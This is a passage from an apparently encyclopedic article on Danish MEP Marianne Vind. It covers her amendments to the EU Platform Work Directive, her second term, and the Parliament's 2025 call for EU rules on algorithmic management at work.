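Most of the proposals in Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Marianne VIND related to 2021/0414(COD)* deal with employment status, unions and the companies the law should cover. Amendment 557 would have made platforms that act as employers follow national law and the collective agreements in their sector. It would also have affirmed their workers' right to join a union and bargain. Amendment 697 called for guidelines on applying the presumption of employment proactively, so that authorities could act without waiting for a worker to complain.

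Amendment 325 would apparently have replaced a passage favourable to platforms. The Commission's wording allowed a platform to offer self-employed workers insurance or training without those benefits counting as decisive signs of employment. The replacement text was a request for governments to protect the people most affected by uncertainty about their status, such as young and migrant workers.

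Amendment 591 fits Danish practice especially well. It would have extended the presumption to cases where unions take industrial action over a collective agreement. It also referred to enforcement "bodies" where the Commission had written "authorities", and counted collective agreements among the rules they enforce. In Denmark, unions and the labour court do much of that enforcement. The changes would have used EU law to let unions bargain for more people.

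None of the nine amendments mentions algorithms. Amendment 864 comes closest, because it would have changed the article on human monitoring of automated systems to require platforms to consult workers and their representatives on "all questions relating to working conditions", including health and safety. Unions could have used it to discuss a new rating system or a change in how the app allocates jobs, but the platform would not have needed the workers' agreement.

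The amendments suggest that Vind's own priorities were employment status and bargaining. They do not show that she had lost interest in algorithms, because a colleague from her group was already leading the work on them. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) praised EMPL's text for keeping humans in charge of penalties and terminations and for giving workers more say over algorithms.

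### What became law

The Parliament approved its negotiating position in February 2023 by 376 votes to 212, according to Euractiv's *EU Parliament adopts position on platform workers directive* (2023). A first deal with the Council collapsed that December. The Commission had wanted a common EU list of five signs that a platform controls its workers, any two of which would trigger a presumption of employment. The final compromise has no such list. The presumption applies when the facts indicate control and direction under each country's law, collective agreements or practice, and the platform then has to prove that the person is not an employee.

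The rules on algorithms are more uniform. The European Parliament's *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms* (2024) lists several kinds of data that platforms may not process, including data on people's emotional state or private conversations and any data collected when they are not working or offering to work. Platforms also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective action.

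Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers by their first working day. At least every two years, they must evaluate the effects of those systems with workers' representatives. They must also check whether the systems create risks of accidents, stress or physical strain, which are recurring concerns in Vind's health and safety report. The personal data protections also cover self-employed people, so they don't have to win a dispute about their employment status first.

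The Parliament adopted the directive on 24 April 2024 by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions. These totals do not show how Vind voted. The majority was much larger than in 2023, probably partly because of the freedom the compromise left to national governments.

A courier would see the change most clearly when a platform closes their account. Suppose a self-employed courier is delivering meals in Copenhagen one night when their phone loses its signal twice, and the platform's software flags the gaps in the location data as a sign of fraud. Without the directive, the courier might find the account closed the next morning, with a standard message and nobody to call.

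Under the directive, the software may flag the account, but a person must decide whether to close it. The platform has to give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The courier can then ask for a review, explain the lost signal and expect a written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Staff who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to overrule them, but someone who approves hundreds of flagged accounts in a shift may add little protection.

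The courier may also claim to have been an employee all along. It would help to show that the app set the fee, tracked each trip and offered less work after refusals. If those facts indicate control under Danish rules, the platform has to prove that the courier was self-employed. If it fails, the closure could count as a dismissal, and the courier could claim notice and holiday pay under the law or any collective agreement that applies. EU governments had until December 2026 to put the directive into national law and can set different tests for control, so a courier using the same app in another EU country could bring the same evidence and lose.

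## Second term and the call for wider rules on algorithms, 2024 to 2026

Denmark held its next European election on 9 June 2024, less than seven weeks after the Parliament adopted the Platform Work Directive. The Social Democrats again won three seats. Vind this time won hers outright, with 28,267 personal votes, and the other two went to Christel Schaldemose (142,198) and Niels Fuglsang (29,135).

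Vind's personal vote had barely changed since 2019, rising by 871. The main difference was that Jeppe Kofod was no longer a candidate, so Vind moved up from fourth to third on the party's list. The party kept its three seats although its share of the vote fell from 21.5% to 15.6%. Of the 15 Danes elected, only Rasmus Nordqvist of the Socialist People's Party had fewer personal votes than Vind.

Working life was not an obvious issue to campaign on in 2024. Folketinget's *Valg til Europa-Parlamentet* (2024), a booklet for voters, lists climate policy, migration and European security in its foreword as examples of what a vote could influence.

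### Posts and files in the new term

Vind kept her roles on EMPL and TRAN. By June 2025 she had also become a substitute on the women's rights committee and returned to the Korea delegation, according to the S&D Group.

Vind named animal transport, a recruitment portal for workers from outside the EU, and public contracts as her three priorities in Europa-Parlamentet i Danmark's *Det skal du holde øje med i 2025* (2025), a brochure for which the Danish members wrote their own entries. She claimed to be the group's negotiator only on animal transport.

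Vind took on that role before the election, and EPRS (2024), the Parliament's research service, listed her as a shadow rapporteur in March 2024. The Commission had proposed new rules in December 2023, including a nine-hour limit on journeys to slaughter. The agriculture and transport committees shared responsibility for the proposal.

Vind wanted stricter rules on journey times, exports outside the EU and space for each animal, and better enforcement of existing law. Denmark exports millions of live piglets a year, and Danish members disagreed about the issue. Fuglsang wanted to limit live transport to eight hours. Asger Christensen, who negotiated for the liberals, replied in effect that modern farming cannot do without such journeys, and asked for rules based on research instead of feelings.

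Vind described the Parliament as deeply split and expected the talks on animal transport to end in the second half of 2025, but they did not. Table.Media's *Animal transport* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the work had been stuck for some time. Members had agreed on a new timetable by then, but the national governments were also moving slowly. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2023/0448/COD* (2023), the official record of the file, still listed it as ongoing that month.

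### Recruitment from outside the EU

The EU Talent Pool is an online portal that matches jobseekers outside the EU with employers inside it. Vind opposed it and feared it would become "a kind of Tinder for social dumping".

Vind explained the objection in a plenary debate on health care staffing on 11 February 2025. The speech appears in *Debate contributions by Marianne Vind*, part of a database of speeches kept by Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party. Vind argued that people arriving from outside the EU have almost no chance of finding out what rights they have in European labour markets. She said employers who exploit this also undercut companies that sign collective agreements, look after the working environment and pay their taxes. She proposed investing instead in people, education and good working conditions.

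The worry is reasonable, because someone whose residence permit depends on a job will hesitate to report the employer. But the portal does not create that dependence. National authorities still decide who gets a permit, and companies can already recruit abroad through private agents. A public portal might even be safer than an agent who charges the worker a fee. Vind's argument supports informing and protecting migrant workers more than it supports opposing the portal.

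Denmark has an opt-out from EU migration law, so the portal would not directly cover Danish employers. It could still affect Danish workplaces, because a company in another EU country can recruit a welder from outside the EU and then send them to work in Denmark. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on the portal in November 2025, despite opposition from Vind and others.

### Public contracts

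Vind wanted public authorities to require companies bidding for their contracts to have a collective agreement and orderly tax affairs. In February 2025 the political groups had not yet chosen their negotiators on the subject, and the Parliament was still preparing its own non-binding reports.

Other Danes on the left had similar aims. In the same brochure, Per Clausen of the Red–Green Alliance wanted to exclude companies that cheat or underpay their staff, and Villy Søvndal of the Socialist People's Party wanted to update the procurement directive to deal with bad working conditions. Clausen led the Left group's work on the reform in EMPL.

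The Court of Justice's 2008 *Rüffert* ruling created a legal obstacle that is especially relevant to Denmark. The court held that a German state could not make a contractor pay its posted workers the wages in a local collective agreement, partly because that agreement did not apply to the whole industry. Danish agreements normally bind only the employers who have signed them or belong to an employers' association that has, so a city that asks every bidder to follow one may face a legal challenge from a foreign company. Later EU law gives authorities more room to set social requirements, but clearer procurement rules would help those that want to do so.

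Such a change would not set anyone's pay. It would let a public buyer insist on pay that unions and employers had already negotiated.

### Rules on algorithms for every workplace

The Platform Work Directive left out most people whose work is managed by software. Warehouses, call centres and shops also use software to draw up schedules, count completed tasks and rank staff. These workers are usually employees already, so they do not need a presumption of employment, but they may know as little as a courier does about how the software rates them.

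On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law covering all workers in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). This is a stronger instrument than Vind's 2022 health and safety report because members adopted it under Article 225 of the EU treaty, which lets the Parliament ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. The Commission can refuse, but it must give its reasons.

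According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, members' main demand was that a person decide whether to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract, change pay or impose a disciplinary penalty. They also wanted those decisions to be open to human review. Software could still supply information or make a recommendation.

Members also wanted employers to tell workers when they use such systems, what data the systems collect and how they affect working conditions. They wanted workers to be able to ask for an explanation of a decision. Some data would be off limits, including a worker's emotional or psychological state, private communications and location outside working hours. Platform workers already have similar protection under the directive.

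A warehouse worker on a six-month contract might carry a scanner that counts the items they pick each hour. Software could use those counts to rank the staff and recommend against renewing the contracts of the slowest tenth. Under the Parliament's plan, a manager would have to make that decision, and the worker could ask what had counted against them. The explanation might show that they ranked low because they had spent most of the winter picking the heaviest goods, and the hourly count ignored weight. Without that explanation, the worker and the manager might both miss the mistake.

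EMPL had approved the text by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The full Parliament passed it by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work*. A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, or 361 of 720, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This request received 90 more votes than it needed.

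The rapporteur was Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party. Vind belonged to the committee responsible, but there is no sign that she had a leading part in the text, and the vote totals do not show how individual members voted. The resolution takes up the committee's paragraph on algorithms in Vind's 2022 report. Vind does not appear to have made any public statement on AI, in working life or elsewhere, since the 2024 election.

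### Is a new law necessary?

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, objected to the plan. Businesses that oppose such a law generally argue that companies already have to follow the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act, and that a third set of rules would add paperwork but little protection.

Wider rules on algorithms would overlap with existing law. The data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. The AI Act classes many systems for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements on testing, human oversight and information. It also bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

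But the existing rules leave gaps. The warehouse in the example could argue that the computer did not decide alone, because a manager signed the letter. The AI Act does not cover every program that manages people, and a simple formula for ranking staff may fall outside it. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. These gaps justify a new law, but it should be narrow, because employers can fairly complain about having to document the same system twice.

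Supporters also dispute that worker protection makes companies less competitive. Buła said Europe could support innovative businesses without giving up high standards. The Progressive Post, a European centre-left magazine, published the more ambitious argument that specific rules on algorithms could raise productivity if they let workers and union representatives help steer the technology and design better ways of working.

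This is plausible, because the people who do a job often know what a performance measure leaves out. But the argument best supports consultation. A ban on reading private messages protects people whether or not it makes them more productive, so its supporters should not need an economic case for it.

For Danish unions, the more difficult question is how detailed the law would be. Danish employers and employees already discuss new technology in cooperation committees at larger workplaces, under a national agreement between unions and employers. An EU law that prescribed its own procedure could interfere with those discussions. Limits on data and a right to an explanation would be easier to combine with the Danish system, since they set a minimum that local representatives can build on. The treaty's exclusion of pay is also less of a problem here than it was for minimum wages, because requiring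 a person to decide on a pay change does not set the level of pay.

### The Commission's plans

In July 2025, before the Parliament voted, the European Commission (2025) answered an earlier resolution by saying it was looking at algorithmic management and AI at work. It promised to consider "appropriate measures" in consultation with unions and employers, but did not commit to a law.

The Commission planned to publish a communication on quality jobs on 3 December 2025 and to start consulting unions and employers at the same time, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee is expected to call for a new directive*. The EU treaty requires two rounds of consultation before the Commission proposes a law on working conditions. Unions and employers may instead negotiate their own agreement, which can then become EU law. The procedure is slow, but it is closer to how Denmark makes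 labour policy than most EU lawmaking is.

Agence Europe's *Psychosocial risks at work* reported that by April 2026 the Commission had scheduled legislation on quality jobs for the end of the year. That legislation was the most likely place for any rules on algorithms. The rules would have to compete for attention with many other initiatives. In *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission*, Sheil (2026) counted more than 400 that the Commission had announced under its seven priorities by September.

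The Commission was also considering whether the same legislation should cover psychosocial risks, another demand from Vind's report, which the Parliament had backed in 2022. Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian Social Democrat, had drafted a new report calling for a directive on these risks. Members of EMPL received it fairly well on 15 April 2026, although some warned about the burden of regulation.

### The platform rules in Denmark

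EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Denmark already had some experience of regulating platforms through collective agreements. In 2018 the union 3F and Hilfr, a platform for private cleaning, signed one of the first such agreements, under which cleaners became employees after 100 hours of work unless they chose to stay self-employed.

That approach soon proved limited for the self-employed cleaners. Hilfr had set a minimum fee for them, but the Danish competition authority objected that this could amount to price-fixing between businesses, and the company agreed in 2020 to drop it. The following year, 3F and the employers' organisation Dansk Erhverv made an agreement for food delivery, which Just Eat joined. Wolt continued to use self-employed couriers, so people doing the same work in Copenhagen could have very different rights.

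The directive lets a government leave implementation to unions and employers if they jointly ask for it, but the state must still cover people without an agreement, such as Wolt's couriers. Danish courts and authorities also need to know which facts trigger the presumption of employment.

Vind has made no known public comment on how Denmark should do this, but her amendments to the original proposal give some idea of her preferences. One, listed by Parltrack, would have added a passage encouraging unions and employers to negotiate agreements on relevant matters, with respect for their autonomy and the right to collective action. This suggests she would favour leaving as much as possible to bargaining. That approach would make the legal test of employment more important, because couriers whom the authorities still regard as businesses could face the same obstacle as Hilfr's cleaners.
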